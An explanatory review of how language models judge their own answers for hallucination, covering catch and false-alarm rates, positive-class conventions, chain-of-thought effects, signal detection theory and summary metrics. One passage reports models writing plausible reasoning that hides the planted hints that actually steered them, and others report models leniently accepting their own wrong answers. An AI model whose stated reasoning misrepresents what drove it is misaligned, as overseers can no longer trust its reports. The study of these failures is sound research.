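# Catching wrong answers and flagging correct ones: the two error rates when language models judge their own answers for hallucination

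## What it means for a model to judge its own answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent answers that are false. One way to look for these errors with little extra computation is to ask the same model whether its answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives an example. A model receives the question "What is 14 x 14?", writes a little working and answers 197, but the correct answer is 196. A separate prompt then asks, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?", and the model assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes".

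The model has accepted a wrong answer, 197, when it could have flagged it. If it had given the correct answer, 196, it could have accepted that or flagged it by mistake. Of these four possible outcomes, accepting a wrong answer and flagging a correct one are failures.

A model's *self-judgement* is its verdict on its own answer. The model *flags* an answer it judges wrong and *accepts* one it judges correct. A *hallucination* is a fluent answer that is factually wrong or, when the model has a source text to work from, not supported by that text. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call these two standards factuality and faithfulness. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but not faithful, while one that accurately repeats the article's mistake is faithful but not factual. Arithmetic errors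 like 197 also count as hallucinations here, since much of the evidence comes from mathematics problems.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection and then judge its own answers. The figures below scale their results to 100 answers.

| | Model accepts | Model flags | Total |
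|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 19.6 | 3.6 | 23.2 |
| Answer is wrong | 38.2 | 38.6 | 76.8 |
| Total | 57.8 | 42.2 | 100 |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that the model flags, here 38.6 out of 76.8, or 50.3%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 3.6 out of 23.2, or 15.5%. The two rates need to be read together, because a model could catch every wrong answer by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Overall, the model's verdict is right for 58.2 answers in 100, but neither rate can be calculated from that figure alone.

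The *error share* is the fraction of judged answers that are wrong, here 76.8%. It affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In the table, about 91% of the flags are on wrong answers. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a test of hallucination detection in scientific peer reviews, only 20 of 1,161 authentic reviews contained a hallucination. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Its catch rate was far better than Qwen3-8B's and its false-alarm rate only somewhat worse, but because so few reviews contained hallucinations, only about 7% of its 272 flags were correct.

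### Which class counts as positive

Most papers use the terms of binary classification, in which one class is "positive" and the other "negative", rather than "catch rate" and "false-alarm rate". The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that the judge labels positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that it labels positive. Either class can be called positive, and papers differ on which one is.

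| Term in the paper | If a hallucination is positive | If a correct answer is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall) | Catch rate | 100% minus false-alarm rate |
| False-positive rate | False-alarm rate | 100% minus catch rate |
| True-negative rate | 100% minus false-alarm rate | Catch rate |
| False-negative rate | 100% minus catch rate | False-alarm rate |
| "True-positive rate up, true-negative rate down" | More flagging | More acceptance |

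The last row is the dangerous one. The same sentence describes a judge growing more suspicious in one paper and more credulous in another.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) treats the hallucination as the positive class, so a false positive is a correct answer that the judge flags. *HalluPeer* and *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language test set, follow the same convention. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, and *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests the step-by-step checking of mathematical proofs, treat "correct" as the positive class. *Verification Mirage* reports an average false-positive rate of 71.0%, which means that the judges accepted 71.0% of wrong answers and caught 29.0%. Under the convention in *Reasoning's Razor*, the same rate would mean that they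 flagged 71.0% of correct answers.

You can't tell from a paper's subject which verdict it treats as positive. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) is about hallucinations, but its positive verdict is the judge's claim that an answer is correct.

Error rates are also easy to misread when the denominator is unclear. For the Qwen3-8B case above, Tu and colleagues report "overconfidence" of 38.2% and "conservativeness" of 3.6%. Both must be shares of all answers, because they and the 58.2% of right verdicts add up to exactly 100%. But the paper describes overconfidence as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge mistakes for correct ones, which sounds like a share of the wrong answers. A reader who took overconfidence as a share of wrong answers and conservativeness as a share of correct ones would compute a catch rate of 61.8% instead of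 50.3%, and a false-alarm rate of 3.6% instead of 15.5%.

Other papers give recall and precision, and leave the false-alarm rate out. With hallucination as the positive class, precision is the share of flags that land on wrong answers. The missing rate then follows, provided that the error share is known:

false-alarm rate = catch rate × (1 − precision) / precision × error share / (1 − error share)

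For the table above that gives 0.503 × 0.093 × 3.31, which is 15.5% again.

The wording of the follow-up question can change what "yes" means. If the question is whether the answer is correct, "yes" accepts it. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025), the question is whether a sentence contains misinformation, so "yes" flags it. A model that generally leans towards "yes" would therefore tend to accept answers under the first wording and flag them under the second.

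### Where the chain of thought enters

A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that prompting a model to write such steps improves its performance on complex tasks, and Kojima and colleagues showed that an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is enough, without worked examples. Developers later built models that reason by default, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. Researchers who want an immediate answer from these models have to suppress the reasoning, which Chegini and colleagues do by starting the model's output with an empty reasoning section.

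When a model judges its own answers, a chain of thought can enter in two places, and they have different effects.

A model can reason step by step while producing its answer, and this changes which answers there are to judge. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 80.8% to 91.6%. The remaining errors were harder to spot from the probability the model gave its chosen option. The AUROC of that signal, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, fell from 80.0% to 76.1%. In their example, the model is asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun and wrongly answers "during the summer" with or without the reasoning steps, but a detector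 gives the bare answer a high suspicion score and the reasoned one only an average score.

The model can also reason while reaching its verdict, in which case the answer is fixed and only the judging changes. A *direct verdict* is a yes or no without written reasoning, while a *reasoning-first verdict* comes after a chain of thought about the answer. Kadotani and colleagues give both versions for the false statement that Paul Mounsey released an album "as a musician from Ireland". The direct verdict is "yes", meaning that the statement contains misinformation. In the reasoning-first version, the model splits the statement in two, finds the part about the album accurate, states that Mounsey is Scottish, and then writes "yes".

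Studies may use chain of thought in the answer, the verdict or both, so "with chain of thought" in a title or abstract doesn't specify which. Lu's mathematics answers include written working, but the verdict is a single word. In Kadotani and colleagues' experiment, the sentences being judged contain no reasoning, but the verdict may. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses chain of thought for both steps.

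Answering and judging are not always separate steps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues searched their models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A reasoning model has therefore often judged its answer once before anyone asks it to. Reasoning before the answer can also affect the later judgement. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it gave an answer and then a confidence score, and that forcing a long chain of thought before the answer greatly improved the score that followed. An experimenter can also show the judge the reasoning behind the answer, as Tu and colleagues do in half of their comparisons.

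In a "reasoning-first" format, the model writes its reasoning before its verdict, but the written steps may not be what produced the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects cases in which hints planted in the prompt steered models to an answer, and the models wrote plausible derivations that almost never mentioned the hints.

### Whose errors the model is judging

The modern form of self-judgment goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. Their prompt gave the model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true, meaning correct, or (B) false. They used the name P(True) for the probability that the model gave to option (A), which is a direct verdict in the form of a number. The model gave this verdict without any reasoning, even for grade-school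 math problems where it had written its solution step by step.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and programming. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were right much more often than its answers in general. Without examples in the prompt, the ratings were poor and mostly close to 50%. A few worked examples improved their calibration, so that answers rated 70% likely to be correct were right closer to 70% of the time. Showing the model several of its own attempts at a question before it judged one of them also helped, mostly where answers were short. The paper's main comparison, between the accuracy of accepted answers and the accuracy of all answers, shows that the ratings carry some information about correctness, but it does not by itself give a catch rate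 or a false-alarm rate.

Kadavath and colleagues had models judge ready-made multiple-choice options as true or false, then used the same format for the models' own answers, which seemed harder to judge. They suggested that a model's samples may lie close to its own boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. For judges of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong. The source of the wrong answers therefore matters a great deal, though later work has often blurred it. Studies of "self-judgement" or "hallucination detection" draw wrong answers from three different places.

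Self-judgement in the strict sense tests a model on its own **natural errors**. The model answers real questions, gets some wrong, and judges the results, as in the Qwen3-8B table. Jin and colleagues do the same with images, freezing the model's answer and showing it to the same model in a fresh conversation. Lu samples eight answers to each question and keeps one correct and one wrong answer from every question that produced both. This makes the even split artificial, though the errors are natural. His main analysis also drops questions on which the model's verdicts were indecisive. Natural errors are especially hard to catch because the gap in the model's knowledge that led to the wrong answer is usually still there when it judges that answer.

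**Falsehoods written on request.** In this kind of test, researchers instruct a model to write something untrue. Kadotani and colleagues took 26,803 factual sentences, had a model paraphrase each one, and then had it change one key phrase to make a false sentence "that seems true". The same model later judged both versions, so half the sentences were false by design. The researchers call these the models' "own hallucinations" in their title. The model did write them, but on request and starting from a true sentence. The researchers recognized this problem and tested for it by masking the changed phrase and having the model fill the gap. It produced the same falsehood 3.17% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 0.775%, and they concluded that their sentences do reproduce actual hallucinations. That conclusion seems too strong, since the model filled the gap with something else about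 97% of the time.

**Other models' answers.** Chegini and colleagues give their judges answers from existing test sets, together with the source text that each answer should follow. Zhang and colleagues had one model, Qwen-2-72B-Instruct, write false answers for 16 models to judge, so nearly all of the judges were assessing another model's answers. Results from judging other models' answers may not apply to self-judgement, because models tend to accept their own mistakes more readily. In *Verification Mirage*, all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than wrong answers from the other five. Lu, Teehan and colleagues therefore report three cases separately: a model judging itself, other models in the same developer's series, and models from other families.

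The judge's input usually has no label indicating which of these set-ups applies. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a language model has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text it received from someone else. Any difference between the set-ups must then come from the answers themselves, either from how familiar they look to the judge or from how far they are from the truth.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with the meaning of the question. They picked out the false answer in 88–97% of pairs from HaluEval, a popular test set of machine-written falsehoods, but in only 69–78% of pairs where people had written the falsehood. HaluEval was easier because its false answers were much further in meaning from the true ones. Machine authorship doesn't really explain the gap, since fresh falsehoods from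 a newer model were about as hard to detect as the human ones. These detectors are not models judging themselves, but a language model that scores well on HaluEval may also do so because the false answers are easy to spot.

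## How average accuracy can hide the two kinds of error

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. Write h for the error share, F for the false-alarm rate and C for the catch rate. A fraction 1 − h of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts 1 − F of those. The remaining fraction h is wrong, and the judge flags C of those. Adding the two kinds of right verdict gives

accuracy = (1 − h)(1 − F) + hC

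When Qwen3-8B judges its own answers, the formula gives 0.232 × 0.845 + 0.768 × 0.503 = 0.582, which matches the 58.2% accuracy that Tu and colleagues measured.

Suppose a researcher tries a new prompt for judging one fixed set of answers, so h stays the same. A higher false-alarm rate shrinks the first term and a lower catch rate shrinks the second, so accuracy must fall if both rates get worse, as long as the set contains both correct and wrong answers.

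Accuracy can fall only slightly even when a judge gets worse at both catching wrong answers and accepting correct ones. If 5% of the answers are wrong, and the catch rate halves from 80% to 40% while the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, accuracy drops by only about 3 points. In a test with a few hundred answers, that drop is easy to attribute to chance, but accuracy does still fall. It can hold steady or rise while one rate worsens only if the other rate improves, the answers being judged change, or the figure is an average over several datasets.

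### One rate improves while the other worsens

Suppose two judges check the same 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The first catches 12 of the wrong answers and flags 8 of the correct ones, so it gives 72 + 12 = 84 right verdicts. The second flags fewer answers. It catches 8 of the wrong ones and flags 4 of the correct ones, so it gives 76 + 8 = 84 right verdicts. Both are 84% accurate, but the first catches 60% of the wrong answers and the second catches 40%.

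If h is the share of answers that are wrong, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate cancels the accuracy gained from a rise of (1 − h)/h points in the catch rate. That is 4 points when 20% of answers are wrong and 19 points when 5% are. When errors are rare, a judge can therefore keep its accuracy high by flagging almost nothing.

A judge can miss most wrong answers and still have high accuracy if few of the answers are wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. People labelled the feedback from six of the writers. Nearly all the feedback each judge saw came from other models, so this is not a test of self-judgement. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, which is a false-alarm rate under 4%, and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.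 Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On that mix, a judge with a 4% false-alarm rate and a 25% catch rate would be 90.7% accurate, while accepting everything would be 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate of the 14, at 53.5%, and also the highest false-alarm rate, at 16.2%. Its accuracy on the same mix would be about 82%, well below the 90.7% for the judge with a 25% catch rate.

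### The answers change

Suppose that reasoning before the answer raises the number of correct answers from 60 to 80 in 100, but the model's verdicts on its answers get worse. The false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 12%, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 50%.

- Without reasoning: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 78.0%
- With reasoning: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 80.4%

Accuracy rises by 2.4 points because the judge is much better on correct answers than on wrong ones, and there are now more correct answers. With the new rates and the old error share of 40%, the formula gives an accuracy of 72.8%. The worse rates therefore lower accuracy by 5.2 points, and the better answers raise it by 7.6.

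Reporting the two rates separately shows the drop in the catch rate, but it doesn't show that the judge got worse. The judge originally caught 24 of the 40 wrong answers, or 60%. If reasoning corrected 20 of the 40, including 14 that the judge would have caught, the judge would catch 10 of the remaining 20, or 50%. The rate would fall even though the judge's verdicts on the remaining errors hadn't changed, because reasoning mostly corrected errors that were easy to catch. To measure the judging alone, an experimenter has to keep the answers fixed and change only how the model reaches its verdict.

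### A bad topic disappears into an average

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives error rates by subject for judges on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The judges saw another model's working with the final answer letter removed, wrote their own reasoning and then gave a yes or no. These are the rates for Gemma 4 31B when it judged answers from Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model in the same series:

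| Subject | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.4% | 12.2% |
| Biology | 43.5% | 25.4% |
| Law | 62.4% | 23.2% |
| Engineering | 89.1% | 52.5% |
| Plain average | 67.9% | 28.3% |

This judge flagged more than half of the correct answers in engineering and missed more than half of the wrong ones in biology, but its average accuracy only makes it look mediocre.

Average accuracy across subjects can also hide a judge's poor performance on one of them. The other judge, Mistral Large, was about 79% accurate on Gemma 3's mathematics answers and 65% on its biology answers, or 74% overall when weighted by number of questions. Accepting every biology answer would have been 77% accurate. Mistral Large caught 34.8% of the wrong biology answers and flagged 25.4% of the correct ones. Fiedler's confidence interval for the gap between those rates includes zero, so the judge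 may have been no better than chance on biology.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Mistral Large flagged 25.4% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers but only 1.2% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but it looked 12.7 points less accurate when measured by the share of answers Mistral Large accepted.

### Separating discrimination from the criterion

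Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a way to tell a judge that can't recognise errors from one that is merely reluctant to flag them. The theory treats each answer as producing some amount of suspicion in the judge. Wrong answers produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge flags every answer whose suspicion exceeds a line. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is how far the line sits above the midpoint between them. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

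d′ = z(C) − z(F)

c = −½[z(C) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

For the judge with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, z(C) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. The more reluctant judge, at 40% and 5%, has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. The two judges differ mainly in how readily they flag answers. For the judge whose rates went from 60% and 10% to 50% and 12% when reasoning was introduced, c rises only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.59, but d′ falls from 1.53 to 1.18.

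If a judge catches a smaller share of wrong answers (C) and flags a larger share of correct ones (F), d′ must fall, because z(C) falls and z(F) rises. c can move either way. d′ can also fall while one of the two rates improves, so a lower d′ doesn't show that both got worse.

Moving the line while keeping d′ fixed traces a curve of possible catch and false-alarm rates, known as the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. Here are five points on the curve for d′ = 1.5, with the accuracy each would give if 20% of the answers were wrong:

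| Criterion c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 89% | 40% | 66% | 75% |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 11% | 84% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 4% | 85% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 1% | 84% | 61% |

Accuracy stays at 84% from the third row to the last, even though the share of wrong answers the judge catches falls from three in five to fewer than one in four.

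A yes-or-no verdict gives one point on the ROC curve. To trace the rest, a researcher needs a graded score, such as the probability the model gives to "yes", and can then vary the threshold above which an answer is flagged. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is about 0.86 for a d′ of 1.5. The AUROC includes thresholds nobody would use, such as ones that flag 40% of correct answers, so Chegini and colleagues also compare judges by catch rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate.

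### What the other summary figures leave out

Youden's J, from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests, is C − F. Balanced accuracy is the average of C and 1 − F, which equals (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank judges in the same order. Neither depends on the error share. In the example where reasoning raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.4%, balanced accuracy fell from 75% to 69%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing a judge by balanced accuracy when the aim is to compare how often different models misbehave. Balanced accuracy rises with J, which is the share of wrong answers the judge catches minus F, the share of correct answers it flags. If a share h of a model's answers are wrong, the judge flags a share F + hJ of all its answers. When two models' true error shares differ by 10 points and J is 0.35, their flagged shares differ by only 3.5 points. A higher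 J brings the flagged difference closer to the true one.

The same relation shows why the flagged share is a poor estimate of the error share. Qwen3-8B flagged 42.2% of its answers, though 76.8% were wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that judges make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. If F and C are known from a labelled sample, the true error share is (flagged share − F)/J. This correction becomes unreliable when J is close to zero. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's biology answers, Fiedler's interval for Gemma 3's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

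In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges flag safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, while Judge B catches 57% with a false-alarm rate of 8%. Judge B has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking a group of models, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew catch and false-alarm rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so about half of its judges were worse than chance. Real judges are not distributed this way, so balanced accuracy's advantage among them could be larger or smaller.

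Balanced accuracy can also hide differences between the two error rates. It weights catch rate and false-alarm rate equally, so a judge that catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 20% of correct ones scores the same as one that catches 50% and flags 10%. Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same J (catch rate minus false-alarm rate) in law and engineering, 0.39 and 0.37, although it missed 38% of wrong answers in law and only 11% in engineering, where it flagged more than half of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy also changes with the judge's criterion for flagging an answer. In the table for d′ = 1.5, it falls from 77% to 61% with no change in discrimination.

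Balanced accuracy can even rank judges in the opposite order to d′. In another case from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 responses are bad. Judge A catches 50 of them and flags 20 good responses. Judge B catches 40 and flags no good ones. They call Judge A better because its balanced accuracy is 61%, against 60% for Judge B. Judge B's false alarm rate is zero and z(0) is infinite, so calculating its d′ requires a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. With this correction, d′ is about 1.3 for Judge A and 2.4 for Judge B. Someone who has to act on each flag would surely want Judge B.

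F1 and precision depend on the error share and also on which verdict counts as positive. Here is how the two judges with 84% accuracy compare:

| Measure | Catches 12, flags 8 correct | Catches 8, flags 4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 67.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Precision of flags | 60% | 67% |
| Precision of acceptances | 90% | 86% |
| F1, flagging as positive | 0.600 | 0.500 |
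| F1, accepting as positive | 0.900 | 0.905 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does not count the cases that a judge correctly labels negative. If flagging an answer is the positive class, F1 leaves out the 72 or 76 correct answers that the judges accepted. Making acceptance the positive class instead leaves out the errors they caught and reverses the judges' ranking.

Precision measures how far you can trust a judge's verdict, but it doesn't directly measure the errors the judge let through. For some uses, precision is the right measure. Lu and colleagues consider a system that keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one. With enough attempts, the share of final answers that are correct approaches the precision of the judge's acceptances. If the model is right 80% of the time, the first judge in the table would raise that share to 90% and the second to 86%.

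*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) argues against balanced accuracy and J in general. For any judge better than chance, the Matthews coefficient equals the square root of J × (precision of flags + precision of acceptances − 1), so it is high only if the verdicts can also be trusted. The advantage is clear in *HalluPeer*, where a detector caught all 20 hallucinated reviews but only 7% of its flags were right. Its balanced accuracy is 89%, but its Matthews coefficient is 0.24. However, the coefficient also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. A judge with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a coefficient of 0.50 when 20% of answers are wrong and 0.22 when 2% are. It is therefore a poor choice for comparing studies, whose error shares differ widely, and none of these summary figures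 replaces C and F.

### Does signal detection theory fit language models?

Calculating d′ from a single pair of rates assumes that the judge's suspicion varies equally among correct and wrong answers. If it doesn't, d′ can change when only the threshold moves. Suppose the spread of suspicion among wrong answers is 0.78 times the spread among correct ones. A judge could have a catch rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 31% at one threshold, and rates of 35% and 7% at a stricter one. The formula gives a d′ of 1.40 for the first pair and 1.12 for the second, although only the threshold has changed.

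*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the theory on the natural errors of three small open models, using 168,000 answers to trivia and Natural Questions items. Cacioli used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the model's confidence, rather than asking the model for a verdict, and measured how well this separated correct answers from wrong ones. He treats "correct" as positive, so the sign of his criterion is reversed here.

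He expected temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to shift the criterion without affecting discrimination, but it changed both. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on trivia, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered the criterion, c, from 2.51 to 1.43 and raised the AUROC, which measures discrimination, from 0.75 to 0.86. The share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes the answers as well as the model's confidence in them, so the two AUROCs come from different sets of answers, and the higher one does not mean that the model knew more.

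In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. On trivia at temperature 1.0, the ratio of the spread among wrong answers to the spread among correct ones was 0.63 for the instruction-tuned Llama, 0.57 for Mistral and 0.78 for the base Llama. A follow-up revised in July, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), gives 0.91, 0.78 and 1.18 for the same models, so the base Llama's confidence now varies more among wrong answers. The revision corrects an automatic scorer that had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to find the right name inside a longer sentence. But this correction doesn't seem to be the main reason for the change, since the follow-up already had 0.86, 0.81 and 1.18 before it. The larger cause is probably that the first study sorted confidence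 into 20 bands of equal width, while the follow-up sorted it into eight groups of equal size.

The follow-up also reports that the curves are nearly straight after z is applied to both rates, as the theory predicts, with an R² of at least 0.988. This is weak support for the theory, because both rates must rise as the threshold loosens, and almost any such curve will look fairly straight.

In the first study, Cacioli compared the probability a model assigned to the reference answer with the probability it assigned to its own wrong answer. Discrimination (d′) was close to zero in most conditions, but between 1.7 and 3.4 when the wrong answers were chosen at random. A model assigns relatively high probability to its own mistakes, so a d′ measured on wrong answers from another source can greatly overstate how well the model distinguishes its own mistakes from correct answers.

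Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested the theory on a different decision, whether a model should act. On one benchmark of tool use, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but the first rarely calls a tool and the second calls one most of the time. To measure sensitivity and criterion separately, they wrote questions about physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to score how much each action would help, from −3 to +3. A model's sensitivity is how steeply its rate of "yes" answers rises with the score, and its criterion is the score at which that rate crosses one half.

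Across 44 open models, sensitivity behaved like an ability, in that it generally rose with size within a model family and agreed with d′ on three of four outside benchmarks. A model's criterion on these questions did not consistently predict its criterion elsewhere. In four of the 16 models also tested with reversed wordings, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no".

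They then tried to move only the criterion. Adding a fixed direction to the internal activations of Mistral-Small-24B raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered c from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3 points. They had considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its starting value, so its stability there is partly a result of that choice. More convincing evidence comes from a further experiment, in which they trained four models to imitate their own altered versions. On every outside benchmark they scored, c moved towards acting, and the AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its starting value on the five where they could calculate it. At least for decisions about acting, then, the criterion can move with little change in discrimination. Accuracy mostly rose for models that had started out too reluctant to act and fell for those that had started out too ready.

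### Leniency as guessing

An older model of judging does without graded suspicion. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had language models grade nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with the reference answers in view and a one-word verdict. They assume that a judge gets the verdict right with probability P<sub>c</sub>. Otherwise it guesses, without regard to the answer, and its guess is "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, which measures its leniency. In terms of the two error rates:

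F = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>+</sub>)

C = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>+</sub>)

Subtracting one from the other leaves C − F = P<sub>c</sub>, so P<sub>c</sub> is Youden's J under another name. Leniency came out above 0.5 for 10 of the 11 language models they list, which fits the low catch rates that Jain and colleagues later found. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging:

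| Judge | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 91% | 4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 88% | 1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 94% | 26% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 66% | 0.3% |

Under the guessing model, JudgeLM-7B and Llama-2-70B are about equally able judges with opposite habits when unsure. Under signal detection theory, the same rates make Llama-2-70B the better judge, with a d′ of about 3.1 compared with about 2.2 for JudgeLM-7B. The results differ because the two theories assume different shapes for the curve of C against F. If judges guess when unsure, changing their leniency changes C and F by equal amounts, so the curve is a straight line. If they have graded suspicion, the curve bends, and catching 66% of errors with only 0.3% false alarms, as Llama-2-70B does, takes much better discrimination.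 One pair of rates per judge isn't enough to tell which theory is right.

The results from Dong and colleagues slightly favor guessing over graded suspicion. The models' rate of "yes" answers jumped just below the point where an action starts to help and was flat on either side, so they answered "yes" to very helpful actions no more often than to slightly helpful ones. A step function predicted the answers as well as a smooth curve did. But the scale measures the situation rather than the model's internal evidence, so graded suspicion could still underlie the answers.

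The judges in Thakur and colleagues' study missed some kinds of wrong answers far more often than others, which random guessing would not do. In a hand-checked sample, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were too vague, such as "December" where the reference was "December 20".

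## Theory: why reasoning before the verdict might change each error rate

The catch rate C and the false-alarm rate F describe a judge's verdicts but don't explain how the judge reached them. A model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict could recall facts it would not use in a one-word verdict, check each part of the answer separately, solve the question again, or argue for the answer it already gave. Each of these would change C and F differently. These are hypotheses to test, and a model may well do different things on different questions.

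The examples below all start from the same direct verdict, with a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 4% (d′ = 1.75, c = 0.88). They differ only in how the same answers are judged. The figures are invented unless a study is named.

### Recalling knowledge

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving the model the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and asking it to continue. They tested recall by asking about the fact in four ways without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

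Suppose that judging works the same way, and that the judge has the relevant fact to hand for a share q of the questions. Thakur and colleagues' guessing model then applies, with q in place of P<sub>c</sub> and g as the probability that a guess is a flag:

C = q + (1 − q)g

F = (1 − q)g

The direct verdict's rates are what we would expect if the model recalled the relevant fact for 46% of questions (q = 0.46) and flagged 7.4% of answers when it didn't (g = 0.074). If reasoning recovers half of the missing facts and g stays the same, q rises to 0.73. The share of wrong answers caught (C) then rises from 50% to 75%, and the share of correct answers flagged (F) falls from 4% to 2%.

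Reasoning lowers F only if the facts it recalls are true. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash answer each of 2,000 factual questions 100 times with reasoning, and used a model with web search to check the facts in that reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the harder of their two question sets, the answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but some of it remained when they compared samples for the same question.

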